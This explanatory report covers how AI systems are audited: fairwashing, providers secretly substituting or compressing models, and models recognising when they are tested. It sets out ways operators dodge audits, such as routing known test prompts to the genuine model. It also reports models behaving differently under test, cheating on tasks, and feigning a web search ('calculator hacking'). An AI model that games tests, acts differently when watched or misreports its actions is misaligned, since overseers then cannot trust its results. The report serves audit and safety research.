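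Public reference data do not work for this purpose. Suppose the auditor compares the grant system's answers with a published file of past decisions and allows it to disagree with 20% of them. The operator can download the file and choose which answers to alter while keeping the disagreements just within the limit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove the general case. If the operator knows which sets of answers the auditor would accept as plausible, it can pick one that is also fair. At least one must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know before testing that no plausible system could be fair. A larger public file doesn't help, because the operator can download that too.

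If the auditor keeps its reference data private, the operator has to guess. Its best plan is to alter as few answers as it can and hope its real system is accurate enough to leave room for the changes. Researchers have already published good methods for this, which they developed to repair unfair models. A dishonest operator can use them to change the answers it sends the auditor and no others.

How much the operator can cheat depends on how much honest error the auditor has to tolerate. Suppose the auditor has private labels for the 400 applications and allows 80 disagreements, and the real system disagrees on 60. The operator can then alter 20 more answers without exceeding the limit. Each alteration can move the gap by half a point, so the operator can hide 10 points of unfairness.

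Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that operators could hide a similar amount in practice. They trained models to predict employment from US census records and to recognise attributes such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. Depending on the task, an operator could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points between groups. The researchers then increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions and used the most accurate model they had trained to set the error limit. The amount an operator could hide shrank to zero only for recognising smiles, an easy task where the limit can be tight because models differ little in accuracy. In the other cases, some unfairness stayed hidden however many questions the auditor asked.

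Private labels also fail when their rates are equal for both groups, because an operator can then make its answers equal without moving them further from the labels. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' mathematical model, the chance of detection in this case is zero. Accuracy checks are more useful where the true outcomes differ between groups, because equal answers will then contain more errors.

Godinot and colleagues present hidden questions as a way to reduce the need for private reference data. Auditors still need some, because canaries are also private reference data. If the operator learns which questions are canaries, q and the chance of detection both fall to zero.

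An insider could leak the questions to the operator. The 400 audit questions are fairly safe, because the auditor can choose them after the operator has committed to its answers, but the auditor has to prepare the canaries earlier. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, consider a related danger, in which several auditors pool their results and some secretly work for the operator. In one simulation, the true gap was 23 points, but two dishonest auditors working alongside 20 honest ones brought the group's estimate within the tolerance by submitting invented counts. Biswas and colleagues reduce the damage by giving less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. The protocol of Godinot and colleagues has no such protection.

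### Honest answers from the wrong model

The operator fills in the table of 2,000 answers itself. The digest shows that the table has not changed since, but not which model produced the answers. An operator could train a second, fairer model, use it for every candidate and keep the old one for tenants. It would then pass without having to choose any answers to alter, and the auditor could read the whole table without finding anything suspicious.

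Only a comparison with what tenants receive could expose this. Canaries allow this comparison if the auditor obtained their answers from the live system. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) test a larger version of it in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. They simulated an operator whose public system gave women favourable results only 24% as often as men. The operator's special interface for auditors changed enough of the women's results to raise that figure to the required 80%. An auditor who used only the special interface would have passed the operator. An auditor who also checked 127 of 750 queries against the public system had a 70% chance of noticing the manipulation.

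The public system did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names, with 94.2% accuracy. Wrong guesses would cause some mismatches between the two sources, so the auditor flagged a problem only when there were more mismatches than wrong guesses could plausibly explain. The accuracy figure has to come from outside the company, because an operator that supplied it could understate it and pass off its own alterations as guessing errors.

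The operator can also switch models after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how unfair the replacement could be if it gave the same answers as the certified model on every question the auditor had checked. Suppose the certified grant system approves 57% of the 1,000 men and 33% of the 1,000 women, a gap of 24 points. The replacement would widen the gap most by approving the 430 men whom the first system refused and refusing the 330 women whom it approved. If the auditor had checked 400 of these 760 cases, the operator could still change the other 360 and widen the gap to 60 points. Checking 400 applications at random would protect fewer of these cases. This worst case assumes a model flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of answers. The ordinary models that Verma and colleagues tested could not deviate as far.

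Hidden questions make this kind of switch riskier for the operator. An operator that doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor read has to keep all 2,000 the same to be safe. But hiding the questions protects only the applications in the candidate set, and only if the auditor later resubmits some of them to the live system. The operator knows the whole candidate set, so it could store the 2,000 certified answers, return them for those applications and use another model for all others. To rule that out, the auditor needs a way to test whether the live system is the model that produced the certified answers.

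## Checking that the model served is the model shown

In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that a different version had earned. The score came from LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their matchups. Meta announced a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

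Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one Meta had entered on LMArena. Meta had accurately labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that there was no notice that the result didn't apply to the free download. Interconnects' *Llama 4* describes many people noticing that the model behaved very differently on LMArena than it did elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended instructions.

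LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In these, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that this put it behind older rivals such as GPT-4o.

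A Meta spokesperson called the experimental version of Maverick "chat-optimized" and said the company tries out all sorts of variants, according to The Technology Express. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters, and promised to update its rules. No rule had specifically forbidden customised versions, but LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, and the experimental Maverick was not one.

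### Picking the best of many

Meta had also tested many other versions privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models on LMArena in March 2025, the month before the launch. A developer could test several variants this way and publish only the score of the one it released. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

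Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose each variant has a true rating of 1200, and chance variation in the votes gives each measured rating a standard error of 10 points. If the developer reports only the highest measured rating, it will probably be above 1200.

| Equally good variants tested | Chance that at least one scores 1210 or more | Average of the highest score |
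|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1200 |
| 2 | 29% | 1206 |
| 10 | 82% | 1215 |
| 27 | 99% | 1220 |

A rival with a single entry and a true rating of 1210 would usually rank below the developer with 27 entries, even though the rival's model is better. The error of 10 points is realistic for a lightly tested model. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

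LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins overlapped, so the two ratings were statistically compatible. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who reports only the best result benefits from this kind of noise.

LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation mixed lucky scores with real differences in quality, and that helping a developer find its best model is one purpose of a leaderboard. For identical models, LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation behind the table gives the same 11 points for 50 variants if the standard error is 5 instead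 of 10, which is plausible with that many votes.

If the winner of the 27 goes through a new round of voting, its new score will average 1200 again, because new votes remove the effect of luck. LMArena's September 2025 policy therefore marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The policy still lets developers test several variants in private, and it does not make the discarded scores public. LMArena's first response disappointed Willison for this second reason, since the discarded scores would show how reliably a company builds good models.

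New votes also wouldn't have corrected the Maverick rating, because voters did like the experimental version. The problem was that customers got a different version. LMArena could test the public version because Meta had published its weights. When a company runs the model on its own computers, somebody has to check which model it is serving under that name.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

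Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how a customer can check one of these services without seeing inside it. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the test compares two collections of answers.

Suppose the housing office's supplier says its assistant runs on a particular open-weight model. The auditor downloads the weights, runs them on a separate computer and sends the same 25 prompts, ten times each, to this trusted copy and to the supplier's service, collecting 250 answers from each. The auditor then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both sources run the same model with the same settings, an answer from the service and one from the trusted copy should match at about as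 many positions as two answers from the same source.

The distance between the two sources is

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two answers from the service, k is the number of positions where two answers match, and E is the average. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, two from the service in 14, and one from each in 11, the distance is 12 + 14 − 22 = 4. The distance would be close to zero if the sources were identical.

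To test whether chance could explain a distance of 4, the auditor can pool the 500 answers, split them at random into two new groups for each prompt, and recalculate the distance. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a distance chance alone produces. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the distances from the random splits, the auditor concludes that the sources differ, with a 5% risk of accusing an identical service.

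Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, for instance by compressing them or adding a hidden watermark to their text. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It was much less effective against the mildest form of compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Swaps to a different model were easier to detect, and the test missed only some of those between Llama models.

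They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the published weights, some by as much as a different model's would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, but the paper states that the company did not see the work before publication.

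Any of the eleven services might have failed because the provider had compressed the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the software that picks each word, rather than because it had swapped the model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

### How much honest services differ

Later research has made the test look less dependable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that two installations of the same model can differ widely on this measure because they use different software. They also set several services to always choose the likeliest next token, which should remove the randomness, but none of the answers to 100 questions exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

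Honest providers choose different temperatures (how randomly the model picks words), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measured what happens when an auditor allows for these differences. The researchers raised the alarm threshold until the test tolerated 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, then simulated a provider that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, the method of Gao and colleagues never detected the substitution.

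Their own method scores each answer separately. The trusted copy reads the answer and calculates how surprising each token is, compared with how surprising it would expect the token to be:

z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) / standard deviation

An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero. A substitute model produces a few answers that look strange at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and flags a substitution if there are more than a set number, between 5 and 8 out of 200 in these experiments.

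This worked much better. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request, the method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. For each of the 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. They based that label on the providers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting, so an undisclosed substitution among the 26 would have distorted the false-alarm figure.

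The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. On short answers, the method detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on the host. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the method almost never detected it, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old version.

False alarms also depend on which legitimate configurations the auditor thinks to include. When Mei and colleagues left out the settings that discourage repetition, the model's own developer failed 27% of audits. A service that openly adds its own instructions to every conversation may well have been running the right model, but it failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

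An alarm is therefore a reason to look for a cause, and the possible causes leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What the customer gets | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Different settings or added instructions | the named model, behaving differently | run the trusted copy with a range of settings |
| An update | a later version under the same name | compare the service with its own earlier answers and its change log |
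| Compression | an approximation of the named model | compare the service with compressed copies |
| Substitution | another model | look for a match with a particular other model |

Compression is hard to classify because a provider can disclose it and charge less, which misleads nobody, or compress the model quietly and keep the savings. It is also harder to establish why a provider substituted a model than to establish that it did. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may send requests to another version because the right one is overloaded.

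Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, treat these questions separately. They studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They tested 24 model offerings from three resellers by comparing the style of the answers with that of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers count a lower score only as evidence that the service behaves differently. They treat a match with a specific other model as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of what the reseller intended. They also avoided contacting the resellers during the audit, in case the services changed in response.

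### Ways past the tests

The simplest way for a provider to cheat is to serve a compressed version of the model. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed version, and the programs did no better than guessing. They also found that the two-sample test detected 8-bit compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, since both groups used 25 short passages from Wikipedia and answers of up to 50 tokens. An auditor should probably try the test on a compressed copy of the model being audited before relying on either number.

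Providers can evade the test even more effectively by sending only some requests to a substitute. Cai and colleagues found that when one answer in five came from the compressed version, the test did no better than chance. This is because, when a share r of requests goes to the substitute, the distance is r² times what it would be for a complete swap. It falls to a twenty-fifth at 20% and a hundredth at 10%, while the provider's savings shrink only in proportion to r. Mei and colleagues' method still works at 10% because it scores answers one at a time instead of averaging over them.

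A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Sending the same prompt ten times, as the original test requires, also looks suspicious. Mei and colleagues' method needs only one answer per prompt, so an auditor can use fresh questions that look like ordinary traffic. Like canaries, these questions stop being useful once the operator can identify them.

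Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no trusted copy to run. Zhang and colleagues used the developer's official service as the reference, which can show that a reseller has swapped the model but not that the developer has. If the housing office's supplier uses a closed model, the auditor can still repeat the March questions in June, but the supplier has already seen them, and new questions would have no March answers for comparison.

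A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring the supplier to deposit a sealed copy of the audited model with a third party, who would run new questions through it on request. But the supplier would have to trust the third party with its most valuable asset, and the auditor would have to trust that the deposited copy was the model demonstrated in March.

### Attested hardware

The other approach, called attestation, is to have the computer certify what it is running. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell AI chips, can create a trusted execution environment, an area whose contents the computer's owner can't read or alter while a program runs there. When the model starts, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the software or a single weight. The chip signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer, and the auditor compares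 it with the hash of the version they tested.

Attestation avoids most of the problems with statistical tests. A compressed model has a different hash from the original, even if its answers are similar. The auditor doesn't need a trusted copy either, because a hash identifies the weights without revealing them. For the grant system, the auditor could require the same measurement both when the operator fills in its table of 2,000 answers and when it later decides real applications.

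The protection appears to slow the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protected model produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%. With a single request the loss was about 15%, but a busy provider rarely handles only one request at a time. The experiment provides little evidence of how much the protection would slow the largest models, which have to be spread over many chips.

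Purely mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer would require no trust in the hardware, but they are far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to produce a proof for one prediction by a small image-recognition model.

Attestation proves only that particular software and weights were loaded in a particular sealed area. An operator could run an attested machine for inspectors and an ordinary one for tenants, so every connection needs its own proof, and somebody has to check it. The measurement also has to cover everything that shapes the answers. If the standing instructions, the filters or the program that assigns requests to models sit outside the sealed area, the operator can change them without changing the hash.

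Cai and colleagues point out that the customer now relies on the chip maker's integrity instead of the provider's honesty. The customer also has to trust whoever published the correct hash and whoever inspected the software, so Cai and colleagues want that software to be open source. This is probably better for a housing office, since Nvidia has little reason to help one supplier cheat the office's tenants, although a flaw in the chip could undermine every service that depends on it. The larger obstacle is that providers have to buy the right hardware and agree to offer the proofs, and a provider that is substituting models has no reason to volunteer.

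Even a perfect match between hashes doesn't rule out that the same weights produce more careful answers when a question looks like a test.

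## AI models that recognise a test

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, describes a pre-release test in which a simulated user kept stating a strong opinion and then reversing it. Claude replied that people don't change their minds like that and that the user was probably testing it. The test lost some of its value even though Anthropic had not swapped the model or prepared the answers, because nobody could be sure that a real user would have got the same response.

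Evaluation awareness means a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Neither implies that the model behaves differently. A pupil who knows she is sitting an exam may still write what she would have written at home. Only a change in behaviour makes an audit's results unreliable, but most published figures measure whether models recognise the test.

### Asking, reading and probing

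The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use, as Needham and colleagues did in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models scored well above chance.

OpenAI later gave GPT-5.2 the same task for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

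Asking a model whether a conversation was a test shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it did so while answering. OpenAI put the question to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that was given the whole transcript. Asking the original copy during the test would have changed the test.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can search that text for remarks about testing. OpenAI searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that a conversation was a test of alignment (whether the model behaves as intended). It also counted any reasoning about the oversight process.

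| What GPT-5.2 was responding to | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Alignment tests | almost 100% | 1.2% to 27% | 62% to 76% |
| Tests of ability, such as maths and coding | 99% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29% |

The zeros in the last row are unsurprising, since those tests don't measure alignment. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so every rate of stated awareness is a lower bound. Stated awareness can even fall while recognition rises. Donnelly and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test situations when UK AISI asked it afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness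 was declining.

The third method examines the model's internal activity, which takes white-box access. Researchers write pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and record the activity that each produces as a long list of numbers. The average difference gives a direction:

v = average of (activity for "real user" − activity for "AI evaluator")

The researchers can then use a linear probe, which scores any other prompt by how far the model's activity on it lies along v. A low score means that the activity resembles the response to an evaluator.

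In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built such probes for six open-weight models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the best probe for each model gave the test prompt the higher score more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the scores barely predicted which answers would mention a test. For four of the six models, the highest correlation was lower than that of a random direction. The models may have recognised tests without mentioning them, or the probes may have measured something else. The test and real prompts came from different collections, so the probes may partly have picked up differences in subject or style.

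To check a probe properly, researchers need to know which prompts the model took for tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get this information by training an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print the symbol § whenever it treated a prompt as a test. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that do this, then trained it to leave tests out of its reasoning. None of the methods they tried, which came from three families and included ten linear probes, reliably predicted the symbol from the model's internal activity.

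Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous cues. That makes the failure discouraging for subtler tests. But the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam, 15% of ordinary conversations and only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a well-known safety test. It seems to depend mainly on the exam format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about safety tests.

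### From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the models of late 2026

Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 includes three measurements of stated awareness, one each from Anthropic's automated auditor, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception. The table lists them with two later measurements.

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate | Earlier models on the same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
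| Sonnet 4.5 | refusals or remarks about a test (Anthropic) | about 13% | not given |
| Sonnet 4.5 | unprompted mentions (UK AISI) | 16.6% | Sonnet 4: 3.5%, Opus 4.1: 1.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | unambiguous mentions (Apollo) | 58% | Opus 4.1: 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | unprompted mentions (UK AISI) | 2.3% | Opus 4.5: 11.0% |
| Mythos 5.2 | internal signs of awareness tied to a choice (Anthropic) | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%, Mythos 5.1: 35%, Opus 5: 32% |

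The rates for Sonnet 4.5 range from 13% to 58% because the testers used different scenarios and counted different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often, but UK AISI found that it was no better than earlier models at identifying them when asked. Opus 4.6 recognised tests better but mentioned them less.

Most later reports describe an increase, but often without a comparable number. In June 2026, Anthropic described stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in prior models. In its summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic noted that the model did not always state its awareness. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, reports that stated awareness rose in Opus 4.8, but that one automated audit suggested a decrease.

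Other developers have seen similar changes. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was also much more aware than its predecessors, with mixed evidence about the effect. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

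The Mythos 5.2 figure comes closest to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator program examines the model's internal activity during each audit conversation, and a judge model scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts of that activity connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. In those conversations, the model might have refused a harmful request or worded its response slightly more cautiously.

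### When recognition changes behaviour

Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 was, in at least some cases, more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed high awareness that it was being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. The correlation does not establish that awareness caused the honesty, because a contrived scenario could lead the model both to remark on being tested and to answer honestly.

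Some researchers have edited models' reasoning to see whether remarks about being tested themselves affect what the models do. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing such remarks changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in real use. The test checks whether an AI agent respects warnings during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models stated that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. All six nevertheless did worse in the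 test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

The models' beliefs about what was being tested may explain this. A warning in a file can look like a malicious instruction planted by an attacker, which an agent should ignore. The success rate was 61.3% when the models identified the correct objective in their reasoning, respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they identified the opposite objective, resisting planted instructions.

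Hsu and Arnesen then changed the models' instructions. Telling the models that this was a test made no significant difference, but stating the correct or the incorrect objective moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The size of the gap between test cases and real cases is uncertain, because the cases matched only approximately and the sample was only six models. The experiment with the instructions doesn't depend on that matching, so it is better evidence that the objective a model assumes affects its behaviour.

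A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable models suggests that newer models may respond more strongly to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same change, Fable 5.1's rate fell from 57% to 53%. The added line both announces a test and hints at the objective, so the result does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's.

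The author calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. Fable 5.2 did cheat on another task, which had flawed scoring but was not built as a trap. A low rate of cheating on obvious traps may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can try to remove the recognition and see what changes. The usual method, called steering, uses the same direction as a linear probe. While the model reads the prompt or writes its answer, the auditor pushes its internal activity towards "real user":

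new activity = old activity + strength × v

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tests steering on a model trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during tests but not in real use. Steering made the model act during tests as if it were in real use. The researchers could tell steering worked because they had trained the model to behave differently in the two settings.

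Nobody has such an answer to check against for a commercial model. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other tests showed limited effects.

Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may have behaved better because it recognised the tests, in which case it will help with more misuse after release than it did in the tests. Alternatively, suspicion of a test may be part of how it spots any misuse attempt, in which case steering disabled a protection that would also work against real offenders. An auditor could compare how often the unsteered model refuses misuse in real traffic with how often it refuses similar requests in tests. Similar rates would make the second explanation more likely.

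Steering also disturbs the model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that one model returned empty answers at some settings. A sensible control is to push the model's activity in random directions with the same strength, which shows how much misbehaviour comes from the disturbance alone. Even then, no customer will use the steered model, so its failure rate does not predict the product's. Steering can also be incomplete, as in Opus 4.6, where thezvi reports that it reduced stated awareness but had little effect on some measures of unstated awareness.

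### How much stated awareness matters

Anthropic argued in the Sonnet 4.5 card that the model's remarks about testing did not undermine the evidence of its safety. Most of these remarks came in scenarios that a human reader would also have found suspicious, and many subtler scenarios covering the same risks prompted none. On most of the dimensions Anthropic studied, the model's behaviour did not differ significantly between tests and pilot use. Anthropic also considered it safer for a model to question an outlandish request than to play along.

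This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the whole assessment was worthless, but it is weaker for rare kinds of misbehaviour, because a short pilot gives a model few opportunities to gain from deception. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that a later card underestimated the model's awareness of being tested, partly because written reasoning doesn't reveal all of it. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already affected alignment test results, and cited work on Sonnet 4.5 and on its own model o3. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model too often stated that it was being tested.

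A model's remark that it is being tested is probably harmless in many tests of ability, since recognising a maths exam need not change the answers. Alignment tests are more vulnerable, because a badly behaved model that recognised one could behave well during it. But auditors can't tell from such a remark whether the result is wrong, or in which direction. They should treat it as a reason to measure how much recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, as OpenAI did with the warnings.

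### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by using real conversations as tests. It introduced these "production evaluations" in December 2025 and extended them in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes a past ChatGPT conversation, removes identifying details and keeps everything up to one of the user's messages. An unreleased model then writes the next answer, and automated graders check it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The research drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

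The replayed conversations rarely looked like tests to GPT-5.2, which labelled 5.1% of them as tests when asked, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of cases, even less often than in real use. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating* suggests this is because broken tools and other surprises can prompt such remarks in real use too.

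Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where the frequency of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it correctly in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2. It attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system.

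This method reuses people's private conversations. OpenAI used chats only from users who allow it to improve its models with their data, and it published only totals. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy but distort the sample. People with sensitive or illegal requests may well prefer temporary chats, so replay could miss some of the conversations that matter most.

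Outside auditors normally can't obtain such data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to AI agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An operator could also train a model to behave well on WildChat, since anyone can download it.

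OpenAI selected the conversations for its own forecasts, graded the answers and checked the results. A regulator could make this process harder to manipulate by supervising the random selection of conversations and requiring the company to deposit its forecasts before release.

Agents are harder to replay, because their next step depends on what a website or program returns. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, using the original records and a matching copy of the code. A judge model tried to tell these simulations from real records of work by OpenAI's employees. It mistook the simulation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the original records and code, the figure was 11.6%.

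That result may not last. According to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), each generation of models notices more inconsistencies in tool responses. A simulation that looked realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next.

### Realistic scenarios, real traffic and rare events

Auditors can also make their scenarios more realistic. Anthropic used a realism filter to reject needlessly implausible messages from its automated auditor. Without the filter, Sonnet 4.5's awareness scores were about 25% higher. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* describes a method that scores prompts with a linear probe, rewrites them to resemble real use and compares the answers to both versions. On 371 role-playing prompts, rewriting raised the average realism score by 30%.

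Filtering out implausible situations and rewriting prompts are both inexpensive and don't require access to private conversations, but they can change what the test measures. The filter may remove the extreme situations that an auditor most wants to examine. A rewritten prompt may be easier or harder than the original, even if it is meant to be equivalent. A better probe score also doesn't guarantee that the model treats the prompt as more realistic.

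Sampling real traffic avoids the need to stage a test. During Sonnet 4.5's pilot use inside Anthropic, another model checked about 10% of its actions in the company's programming tool. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) looks for failures through users' reactions. This can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but it misses errors that users believe, such as a wrong deadline given to a tenant. Any check of real traffic also requires a person or program to read what users wrote.

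Sampling finds failures only after they have happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests and monitoring before letting staff use the model again. Starting with a small group at least limited who could be harmed.

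Some misbehaviour may appear only in real traffic. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* points out that a misaligned model could pass tests without recognising them, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when it was confident that the situation was real. A low rate of test recognition would then provide little reassurance, and even a replayed conversation would reveal the misbehaviour only if the model took it for a real one.

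None of these methods can reliably detect rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI suggests replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. But past conversations can't show what a model would do with powers that no earlier model had. Giving an untested agent control of a hospital's live network to find out would be unsafe, and newer models may recognise a mock-up as a test even if current models don't.

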